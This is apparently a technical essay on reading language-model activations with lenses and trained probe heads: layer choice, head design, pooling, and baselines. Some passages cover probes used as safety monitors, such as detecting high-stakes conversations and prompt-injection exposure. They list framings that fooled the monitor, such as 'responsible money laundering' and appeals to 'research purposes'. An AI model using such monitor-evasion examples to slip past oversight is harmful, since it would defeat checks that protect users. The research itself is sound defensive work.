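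Including later tokens matters a great deal. Nanda gives the example of a model that processes "Michael Jordan" and retrieves the fact that he played basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may be useful twenty words later. He points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single token score only slightly better than the logit lens. This supports Voita and colleagues' point that a token's middle-layer activation also supplies information to other tokens.

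The lens finds some abstract properties of the kind that matter for heads, such as whether a text is fabricated, which can't be determined from any single word in it. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. At a token inside them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply never mentioned the results.

### A band from 38% to 92% of the depth

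In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. From a depth of about 0.38 to 0.92, equivalent to layers 12 to 29 of the 32-layer running example, the readings concentrated on a few tokens, and the same concepts tended to persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token and concepts persisted less. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a *workspace*, after a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it.

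In multi-step arithmetic, intermediate results appear within the band in the order the model needs them. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the top reading in Opus 4.5 was 21 at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. So "in the middle" can mean quite late if the model has to compute other things first.

The two ends of the band need different interpretations. At the last layer, an activation can affect only the prediction of the next token, so a lens based on effects on the output has to show that prediction. The switch near the end therefore doesn't mean that sentiment or other abstract information has disappeared. A trained head may still read it, as Cheng and colleagues found for sentiment and toxicity.

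The early layers may look noisy because they lack abstract content, or because the average Jacobian is a poor guide to layers so far from the output. An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests a real change at a depth of about 0.38. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 0.38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

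This shows where the model resolves an ambiguous word, at least for country names, but not where it evaluates a whole post.

### Changing what the lens finds

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Let V contain the lens directions for the two concepts, and let c contain the amounts of each in the activation h. If c′ is c with its two numbers exchanged, the new activation is

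h + V(c′ − c).

If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, swapping the two amounts leaves it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Exchanging the internal representations of "spider" and "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt. In 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

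Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percentage points earlier in the model's depth than exchanging the answers. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have started to work at the same depth, so the model evidently used the intermediate concepts to compute the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations at every layer.

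In another experiment, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vectors accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of their variance. Swapping only that part changed the model's answer 61% of the time, while swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time. When the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value, swapping the rest changed the answer only 6% of the time.

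### Replication and limits

Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the lens. Nanda considers the central claim replicated, but the middle band seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. The multilingual tests worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

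Results in Qwen were also less convincing for questions with an intermediate step. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. His replication is therefore stronger evidence for a middle band of readable concepts than for the particular chains of reasoning found in Claude.

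The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a more diffuse idea may not appear at all. Even within the band, some readings make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know how well the pattern holds in much smaller models, which matters for comparisons with GPT-2.

The name "workspace" suggests a comparison with consciousness that the evidence about layers doesn't require. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see many similarities between the model and their theory of consciousness, but they also note that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent from the model. The choice of layer doesn't depend on whether the comparison holds.

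### Predicting brain activity

Researchers have also used language models to predict brain activity. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to scan people as they listen to or read a text. They run a model on the same text and fit a linear regression from one layer's activations to the signal at each small region of the brain. Repeating this for every layer is a layer sweep that uses the fMRI signal as the labels.

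This means the brain studies depend on the trained-head method, but they test it on a very different target, for which nobody had to define or label an abstract property.

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) uses fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. Predictions of brain activity were best from layer 17 of 24 in OPT-1.3B (a relative depth of 0.71) and layer 13 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (0.41). Both layers gave better predictions than the last layer, but their relative depths differ enough that "the middle" is only a loose description.

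"Abstract" means whatever a model represents about language beyond the properties of individual words. Cheng and Antonello argue that models match brain activity because they build up such features, rather than because they predict the next word. In OPT-1.3B, a tuned lens began to predict the next token much better just after layer 17, where predictions of brain activity started to get worse. The change was more gradual in Pythia. As models got larger and trained for longer, the layer that best predicted brain activity moved earlier.

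The layers that predicted brain activity best also had high intrinsic dimension, and during Pythia's training both measures came to peak at the same layer. That makes it less likely that the match simply reflects a layer's position, but it's still a correlation from a few models and three listeners. The primary auditory cortex, which processes basic properties of sound, didn't follow the pattern seen in areas that process language.

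López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they support an advantage for intermediate layers. Of these, 22 predicted brain activity from model representations, so most of the evidence comes from the same basic method. One of the studies, by Merlin and Toneva, found that the match between model and brain in language areas persisted after accounting for word-level information and next-word accuracy. Another, by Lin and colleagues, found that larger models' apparent advantage shrank or reversed after accounting for their longer vectors. That result is about model size, but it illustrates that a regression with more inputs can fit better without the model understanding the text better.

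### What can be read and what the model uses

Belinkov's warning that a probe may find something the model doesn't use applies to these methods too. The logit lens, the Llama 2 experiment and the brain studies only read activations. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the layer deletions, the Jacobian lens experiments and Nanda's replication included interventions. Exchanging a single concept gives much more specific evidence about what the model uses than deleting a whole layer, which shows that the layer matters.

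Gurnee and colleagues tested the difference by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same kinds of passage with different tasks. They replaced the name of a passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French", or changed a count of the characters in a line from a number in the forties to one in the sixties.

| Task | Could the lens read the property? | Did the exchange change the output? |
|---|---|---|
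| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State the number of characters in a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with lines of the right length | No | No |

When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, the lens found "Spanish", but changing it to "French" didn't stop the model from writing in Spanish. The model must have used some other representation of the language, so finding a concept with the lens doesn't prove that the model is using what the lens found. In the last task, the model had to keep track of line length to break lines correctly, yet the lens found no count, so it can miss information that the model has.

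The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero when the range was widest. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were grammatical, or finding answers in a given passage.

The experiment shows that the model can classify sentiment without most of the strongest concepts in its J-space. It doesn't show that sentiment lies outside the J-space, because the researchers deliberately kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next. In a sentiment task, these probably included the possible answers, so the experiment may have kept the directions that mattered most.

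### How well this fits the engagement result

The two layers that nostalgebraist's GPT-2 head read match the band from 0.38 to 0.92 of the model's depth only loosely. Layer 24 is inside the band, but the band covers 54% of the model, so a layer chosen at random would fall inside it more often than not. Layer 8 is at a depth where the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise.

The bot's heads did badly on the later layers, which fits less well with the results from Sonnet 4.5, where the readable band continues almost to the end. In a model with 48 layers, that band would end at about layer 44. GPT-2 is much smaller and older, so its band could have ended earlier. It's also possible that predicting engagement requires something the lens doesn't measure.

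The other methods make it more plausible that the middle layers carry abstract features. Features shared across languages, concepts that persist over several tokens, and the ability of activations to predict brain responses all tend to peak somewhere between the early layers and the last few. A head that predicts engagement plausibly needs this kind of abstract information, since knowing the next word alone is little help in predicting whether people will enjoy a post.

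But agreement on depth doesn't show that the same features are involved. An activation in the middle of a model contains thousands of numbers, and the J-space accounts for only a small part of their variation. The head can use all of that variation, including information about the topic, the writing style, the length of the post and signs of a joke that don't correspond to any single word.

The closest evidence about jokes comes from Nanda's team, who found that in Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" ranked highly after ambiguous sentences, including the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers pushed activations away from those tokens, the model recognized puns less often and sometimes took the sentence literally, replying with advice about eggs. The result is preliminary, because they chose the prompts by hand and removing the tokens'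 directions had little effect. Still, a signal that a sentence has a second meaning would help a head predict what Tumblr users will like.

One could look for such overlap by splitting the weights of a linear engagement head into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Each post's score is then

w·x = w(J)·x + w(rest)·x,

apart from the constant, and one can measure how well each part predicts engagement on new posts. If the first part did nearly all the work, the head would probably be relying on concepts that the lens can name. Finding out whether the base model also uses them would take an intervention, such as removing those concepts while the model writes and checking whether its posts become less popular.

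## Choosing the head

The engagement head in that calculation was linear, but the ones nostalgebraist built contained whole transformer blocks. Several other designs are between these two in size, and how a head pools tokens can matter more than its size.

### From a weighted sum to a transformer block

A linear probe can't detect a property that depends on how two entries of the activation combine.

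A small multilayer network can. With one hidden layer, its score is

v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b,

where each row of the matrix W computes its own weighted sum, c holds a constant for each row, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and v weights what is left. As with a linear probe, the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. In the invented late layer described earlier, a reviewer's opinion was the product of two entries, each either 1 or −1. A network with two hidden units can compute that product:

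score = 1 − ReLU(x(1) − x(2)) − ReLU(x(2) − x(1)).

The score is 1 when the two entries are equal, which means the reviewer likes the film, and −1 when they differ.

An *attention probe* takes the vectors of all the tokens as input and learns which tokens to rely on. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* It has two learned vectors, q and v, and for a text of n tokens its score is

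a(1)(v·x(1)) + a(2)(v·x(2)) + … + a(n)(v·x(n)),

where the weights come from a softmax over the tokens:

a(j) = e^(q·x(j)) / (e^(q·x(1)) + … + e^(q·x(n))).

In a film review, q might give high weights to tokens where the reviewer expresses an opinion and low weights to the plot summary. A multilayer network applied to the average of all the tokens can't do that, because averaging loses track of which token contributed what. But an attention probe still scores each token with a weighted sum, so it can't solve the two-entry problem without a multilayer network in front, which Kramár and colleagues added to theirs.

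A full transformer block followed by a linear layer can also compare tokens with each other. An attention probe uses the same q for every token, whereas a block computes separate attention weights for each token, based on how well that token matches each earlier one. The block could learn, for example, to detect that the last line of a post contradicts the first. The base model's layers have already made many such comparisons, so adding a block helps only if those layers left out a comparison that matters for the label.

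### What each head costs

The table gives the size of each head for vectors of 4,096 entries. The last column compares each head's computation with that of a 32-layer base model with 8 billion parameters, which needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token.

| Head | Parameters | Share of the base model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 | 0.00005% |
| Attention probe, one q and v | 8,193 | 0.0001% |
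| Attention probe, eight pairs of q and v | 65,537 | 0.0008% |
| Multilayer network, 64 hidden units | 262,273 | 0.003% |
| Transformer block and linear layer | about 201 million | 2.5% |

In a GPT-style block, attention uses four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 entries, and the feedforward network uses two that are four times as large. Together they have 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million, parameters. Comparing the tokens with each other takes more computation, which grows with the length of the text.

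One block adds only 2.5% to the computation, but detecting twenty properties with twenty separate blocks would add 50%, plus about 8 gigabytes of memory. Twenty linear probes would still add almost nothing. Shrinking the vectors first greatly reduces the computation and memory a block needs. A matrix that reduces each vector from 4,096 entries to 256 has about 1 million parameters, and a block for vectors of 256 entries has another 0.8 million, so the whole head is less than 1% of the size of a full-width block.

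The comparison changes if the base model runs only as a classifier and can stop early, because the later layers then don't have to run or be in memory. A block on layer 16 of 32 takes about as much compute as running 17 layers, while a linear probe on the last layer requires all 32. For a dedicated classifier, the choice of layer therefore affects compute far more than the choice of head.

### Turning many tokens into one score

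Let s(j) be a linear probe's score for token j. The simplest pooling methods use the last token's score, the mean of all the scores, or the maximum. Others lie between the mean and the maximum:

- A *moving average* updates a running value at each token, m(j) = α·s(j) + (1 − α)·m(j − 1), and uses the highest value it reaches. Kramár and colleagues, who credit the method to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), set α to 0.5.
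- The *maximum of rolling means* averages the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.
- *Softmax pooling* is a weighted average in which token j's weight is proportional to e^(s(j)/φ). A low temperature φ makes the result close to the maximum, and a high one makes it close to the mean.

Two hypothetical texts of 1,000 tokens illustrate how much the choice matters. One has a harmful 10-token passage in the middle, where each token scores +8. The other is harmless but has one stray token that scores +8. All the remaining tokens in both texts score −1.

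| Pooling | Harmful passage | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 7.99 | 3.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means, ten tokens | 8.00 | −0.10 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 7.89 | 7.01 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | −0.48 | −0.95 |

With a threshold of zero, only the rolling means give the right answer for both texts. The mean misses the passage because the 990 ordinary tokens pull the average below zero, while the maximum and the moving average give a false positive because of the stray token. The last token can do better than in this example, since the base model's attention may carry information about the passage to the end of the text.

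An attention probe's result depends on its learned q. Its score for the harmful text is positive only if each token in the passage gets more than about 12 times the weight of each token outside it. If the text had 100,000 tokens, the ratio would have to exceed about 1,250. A q that works well on short training texts can therefore fail on long ones.

The maximum has the opposite problem on long texts. If each harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, then the chance of a false alarm in a text of n tokens is

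1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000.

| Length in tokens | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

Scores within a text are correlated, so the real increase is slower, but a longer text still has more scores that could wrongly push the maximum over the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms on long texts, but the classifier would miss more harmful short ones. Rolling means cause fewer false alarms because averaging ten independent scores cuts their random variation by a factor of about three, so a harmless window is much less likely to reach the threshold.

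### Detecting high-stakes conversations

In the invented text, a short passage determined the answer. For other properties the whole text matters, and the best pooling method is different. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six heads on one such property, whether a conversation is high-stakes. A conversation is high-stakes if the language model's output could have serious consequences in the real world, as when someone asks it for medical advice.

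To get training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write a message that someone in each situation might send. The roughly 8,000 messages varied in tone, length and style and were in English, French, German or Hindi. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those rated from 4 to 7. They also removed messages with giveaway words such as "trivial", because the heads could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes.

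The test data consisted of 6,461 texts from six existing collections, including medical records, conversations about mental health, and deliberate attempts to provoke a language model. GPT-4o labeled half of the texts as high-stakes. None of the training data came from these collections, so the test involved a large distribution shift.

The heads take their input from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, a relative depth of 0.39. The researchers chose this layer by cross-validation on the invented messages, using an early version of the head. In a later sweep with mean pooling, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. Layer 31 is earlier than the relative depth of 0.6 suggested above as a first choice, but because the decline was slow, a somewhat later layer would probably have been almost as accurate.

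All six heads were linear in each token's vector and differed only in how they pooled across tokens, using the last token, the mean, the maximum, rolling means over 40 tokens, softmax pooling with a temperature of 5, or learned attention. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed little from each other. The last token did consistently worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the top three did well because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. On one of the medical collections, maximum pooling nearly matched the top three, perhaps because specific words are enough to judge the stakes there.

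The researchers picked the attention probe as their main head because it did best on their development data, though softmax pooling scored slightly higher on the test data. They compared it with language models prompted or fine-tuned to judge the stakes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUROC over the six collections and the researchers' estimates of operations per token.

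| Monitor | AUROC | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 8,192 |
| Attention probe on Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | 10,752 |
| Attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 16,384 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.877 or 0.916 | 16 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.929 or 0.970 | 140 billion |

The prompted models have two scores because McKenzie and colleagues report different ones in different parts of the paper. The probe on the 70B model ordered only about a fifth more pairs wrongly than the same model did when prompted if the prompted model scored 0.929, but almost three times as many if it scored 0.970.

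If Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user, a probe on it takes about a millionth of the computation of the prompted 8B model, by the researchers' count. They count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for language models but apparently as one for probes, so the true ratio is nearer half a million to one.

With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be reliable enough to block users by itself. But probes can reduce the compute that language models need. The fine-tuned 8B model did as well when it judged only the 40% of texts where the probe was least certain as when it judged all of them.

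The probe was much better than a classifier that used only word statistics, but single words could still mislead it. A question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" scored as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and a request for ways to harass people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel plan. Learned attention can also give too much weight to an innocent explanation. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high v·x, but q gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", so the overall score was low.

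GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. The researchers also labelled some of the texts by hand, and their labels largely agreed with GPT-4o's.

### Where attention probes help

EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* found a less consistent advantage for learned attention. It tested two small Gemma models, at three layers each, on two collections of datasets. The probes had one, two or eight pairs of q and v and added the results together. They also learned to favour tokens near the beginning or end of a text.

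In one collection, mean pooling usually beat the last token, and attention probes with eight pairs mostly beat mean pooling. Attention probes with a single pair gave mixed results. In the other, the last token usually beat mean pooling, and even attention probes with eight pairs were not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are "mostly comparable" to whichever of the two simpler methods suits the dataset.

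The attention probe's results in the second collection can't be due to a lack of capacity. An attention probe that weights the end of the text strongly enough is equivalent to a last-token probe, so it could have matched that probe's performance, but training didn't reliably find that solution. The training method mattered for simple heads too. Mean pooling improved when EleutherAI switched from AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, to LBFGS, which also uses estimates of the loss function's curvature. A training method that suits one head better than another can easily skew a comparison between them.

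The gain from attention can be much larger on long texts with evidence in unpredictable places. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions from the reasoning it wrote before answering. They trained heads on every layer of the 671-billion-parameter model, cutting the reasoning off at random points so that the heads would work at any length. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at every layer, but attention probes could predict the answer from layers in the second half of the model.

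The likely reason is that only some tokens contain information about the answer, and an arbitrary token in the middle of an argument often doesn't. An ordinary layer sweep with last-token probes would have suggested that no layer contained the answer.

### Heads on sparse autoencoder features

A linear head can take the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder as input instead of the activation. The result is a multilayer network whose hidden layer the autoencoder learned without labels, so one might expect it to do well when labels are scarce.

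Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Two of them, detecting clickbait and predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, are closer to engagement than most tasks in layer sweeps. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary heads did best. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with heads fitted to raw activations, including logistic regression, small multilayer networks and decision trees.

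For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, then checked whether including feature heads among the options improved the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose a feature head for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Feature heads did not help with fewer examples or unbalanced classes either, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression on noisy labels.

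They also often did worse on texts unlike the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about half a million features to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. They found that heads on the autoencoder's features did better than heads on raw activations in most of the tasks.

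Pooling may explain much of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's maximum over all the tokens. This suits features, since a feature for threats can be strong at one token and zero elsewhere. It suits the entries of a raw activation much less, because they usually have no meaning individually, so a head on raw activations needs a different way to combine tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues took maximums over tokens, feature heads outperformed last-token heads in 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2% when both used the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes on raw activations to the comparison.

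Tillman and Mossing didn't test attention probes. They found that scaling the raw vectors to the same length and then averaging them did substantially worse than using the last token. The scaling suggested earlier to get some of the benefit of normalized activations may therefore hurt performance, so it should be compared with the other pooling methods on validation data.

*Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, also favours features. It describes heads that find personal information in text for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire reports that feature heads did best when trained on synthetic data and tested on real data, and that they also did better with noisy labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage in these conditions. Goodfire's account covers a single task, and the company sells such methods, so Kantamneni and colleagues'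 results on 113 tasks are a better guide for a new task.

If someone has already trained an autoencoder for the right layer, a feature head still takes little compute to try. In the running example, computing half a million features would take about 2 billion multiplications per token, but the head uses only a few of them. Tillman and Mossing replaced their autoencoder's activation function with one that lets each feature be computed separately. With such a function, 128 features take about half a million multiplications per token.

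### Does a larger head change the best layer?

A larger head can do some of the computation that later layers would otherwise do. A transformer block on layer 12 could learn to compute what the base model computes in layer 13, or something more useful for predicting the label. A small multilayer network could recover information from a late layer that a linear probe can't extract, as in the film example. Larger heads should therefore reduce the differences between layers, and they might change which layer works best.

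The few available tests have found that the best layer changes little with the type of head. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes that predicted directions and angles from verbal descriptions of someone turning around. The nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy with both kinds of probe rose up to layer 20 and fell from layer 21 to layer 28.

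*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested heads that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions. Linear probes on layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 had AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.972, with an average of 0.964. Joining three neighbouring layers lowered the average to 0.956. Multilayer networks did worse, scoring between 0.892 and 0.947 on single layers. Every head had the same learning rate and only ten passes through the training data, which may have suited linear probes better. But linear probes already did well on every layer tested, so a larger head had little room to improve on them.

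*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also found that logistic regression was the most accurate of several small classifiers tested layer by layer. Accuracy usually peaked at intermediate layers.

None of these studies compared a full transformer block with a linear probe on every layer. That comparison would show whether nostalgebraist's preference for the middle layers depended on using block-sized heads. Until someone runs it, a sensible compromise is to train a linear probe on every layer, then train the larger head on the best layer, one about a quarter of the model's depth earlier, and the last layer.

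### Matching the head to the amount of data

The numbers here are rough because the studies don't give exact cut-offs. These numbers are also meant for fairly reliable labels. Engagement counts are so noisy that ten thousand posts labeled with them may only be enough to train the kind of head you could train with a few hundred clean labels.

With fewer than about a hundred labelled texts, good choices are a linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights, or a classifier based on the difference between the two classes' average activations. Mean pooling is a good default because McKenzie and colleagues found that it performed best with little training data, while attention and softmax pooling needed more data to overtake it.

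If extra computation is acceptable, adding a question to each text can reduce the training data a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing added questions such as whether the text contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Their probe also worked well on new kinds of text. This method takes another run of the base model, but if the question comes after the text, one run over the text can be reused for many questions.

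Invented examples can also help. McKenzie and colleagues trained a head on their GPT-4o messages, then continued training on a few texts from the collections they wanted to classify. As few as 32 real texts improved the results, and with more of them the head outperformed the prompted 70B model. The invented data still helped when they had 256 real texts. For engagement, one could use a language model to predict which posts will do well, train a head on those predictions, and then continue training on real counts, though the head might learn the language model's biases about which jokes are good.

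With a few hundred to a few thousand texts, logistic regression is still the best default head. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five methods on raw activations with up to 1,024 examples, and logistic regression was most often the best. The most useful experiments at this size compare pooling methods, namely the last token, the mean and an attention probe, plus rolling means if a short passage can determine the label.

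Attention probes with several pairs of q and v, and multilayer networks with 64 or more hidden units, are worth trying once you have tens of thousands of texts. It helps to train each from several random starting points, since differences between runs can be as large as differences between designs.

A full transformer block has about 200 million parameters to fit, so it makes most sense with hundreds of thousands of texts. With that much data, fine-tuning the base model is also an option. With less data, the block makes most sense in its smaller version, which has 256 entries per vector.

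## Testing whether the head has learned the property

Training rewards a head for separating the labels, whichever feature it uses. An engagement head might learn what makes a post funny, but it might also learn a *shortcut*, a feature that correlated with likes in the training data but won't help when the head is in use.

People mostly publish posts that begin "good morning" in the morning. If more Tumblr users are online then, the greeting predicts likes, but adding it to a midnight post won't give it the morning's larger audience. A reply that names a popular blogger may do well only because that blogger reblogs it. A familiar format, such as a list of confessions, may come mostly from blogs with many followers. If the training data mixes posts by people with posts by a bot, and people's posts do better, a head can score well by recognizing machine-written text, which doesn't help choose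 among ten drafts by the same bot.

Length is a harder case. If readers like short posts because they are short, a head that scores them higher has learned part of what makes posts popular, but if short posts did well only because the biggest blogs published them, it has learned a shortcut. An ordinary test score can't distinguish these cases, because a random split puts the same pattern in the training and test sets.

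### Cheap baselines

The first test is whether a simpler method gets the same score on the same split. The baselines need as much tuning as the head, including some allowance for the layer sweep, because trying many layers gave the head many chances to score well by chance.

| Baseline | What it means if it matches the head |
|---|---|
| Length, author and time of posting | The score needs no understanding of the text |
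| Logistic regression on word counts | Vocabulary is enough |
| Logistic regression on vectors from a small text-embedding model | The property takes some reading, but not this base model |
| The base model's own answer or confidence | The head finds nothing that the output doesn't already reveal |
| The same head on an untrained copy of the base model | The base model's training contributed nothing |

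If the head and the word-count baseline tie, results on this dataset can't show whether they use different information. Both take little compute to run, but the word-count baseline doesn't need retraining every time the base model changes.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a head's score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the text can predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The head's share of the gap is

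U = (head's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose the text determines 20% of the variance in engagement, word counts account for 5%, and the head accounts for 11%. Then U = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4. The head covers 40% of the gap between word counts and the best possible score, even though its score looks poor by itself.

Garg applied this to several well-known probes. One set predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every published probe score was within that classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so they could be inferred from the words alone. Garg notes that the model may still represent its users' attributes, but that these accuracies can't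 show that it does.

Probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world did better. Predicting the coordinates from short letter sequences in the place names gave an R² of 0.61, presumably because names in the same country look alike, and the probes explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variance. Within New York City, letter sequences gave an R² of 0.33 and the probes gave 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes showed no clear sign of a map of the city.

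The untrained copy can be a strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained heads to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. A linear head on ELMo's first layer was right 97.2% of the time. When they replaced the recurrent layers with an untrained network on top of the same word vectors, a linear head was right 96.3% of the time. Random layers preserve information about which word it is, and that is often enough to predict its part of speech.

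### The base model's own confidence

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads detect a model's wrong answers better than the model's own confidence does. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained logistic regressions to predict from the activations whether each answer was right. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, adjusted for length. The last two columns give each method's AUROC.

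| Model | Answers right | Head | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117M | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the heads in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. With 500 questions, each AUROC in the larger models has a standard error of about 0.025, so any one of the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could be due to chance. The gaps in the two largest models are harder to explain that way, although the gap for Pythia 6.9B is 0.157 in the abstract and 0.101 in the detailed results. The comparison favoured the heads in one respect, because each head's score comes from its best layer and best position in the answer.

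The heads' main remaining advantage is that they can give a warning before the model has written anything. At that point their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which is weak. Roy and colleagues suggest that in larger models the signal is strongest at that point. The difference between that point and the fourth token of the answer was significant in two of the seven models, and they report that one result remains significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. But with seven tests, that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, and theirs is 0.012. The model's probabilities for the first token are also available before it outputs anything, so they provide a baseline that needs little extra compute.

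An engagement head scores existing drafts, so an early warning doesn't help it. Confidence isn't a natural baseline either, because it measures how predictable a post is, and highly predictable jokes are rarely the funniest. The closest equivalent is the probability the base model gives to "yes" when asked whether the post will do well.

### Control tasks

A head might also score well by memorizing which words or authors go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how easily it can do this. In their control task for parts of speech, every distinct word gets a random category that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "cat" happens to get "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help, so the head has to recognize each word and memorize its category. They define

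selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

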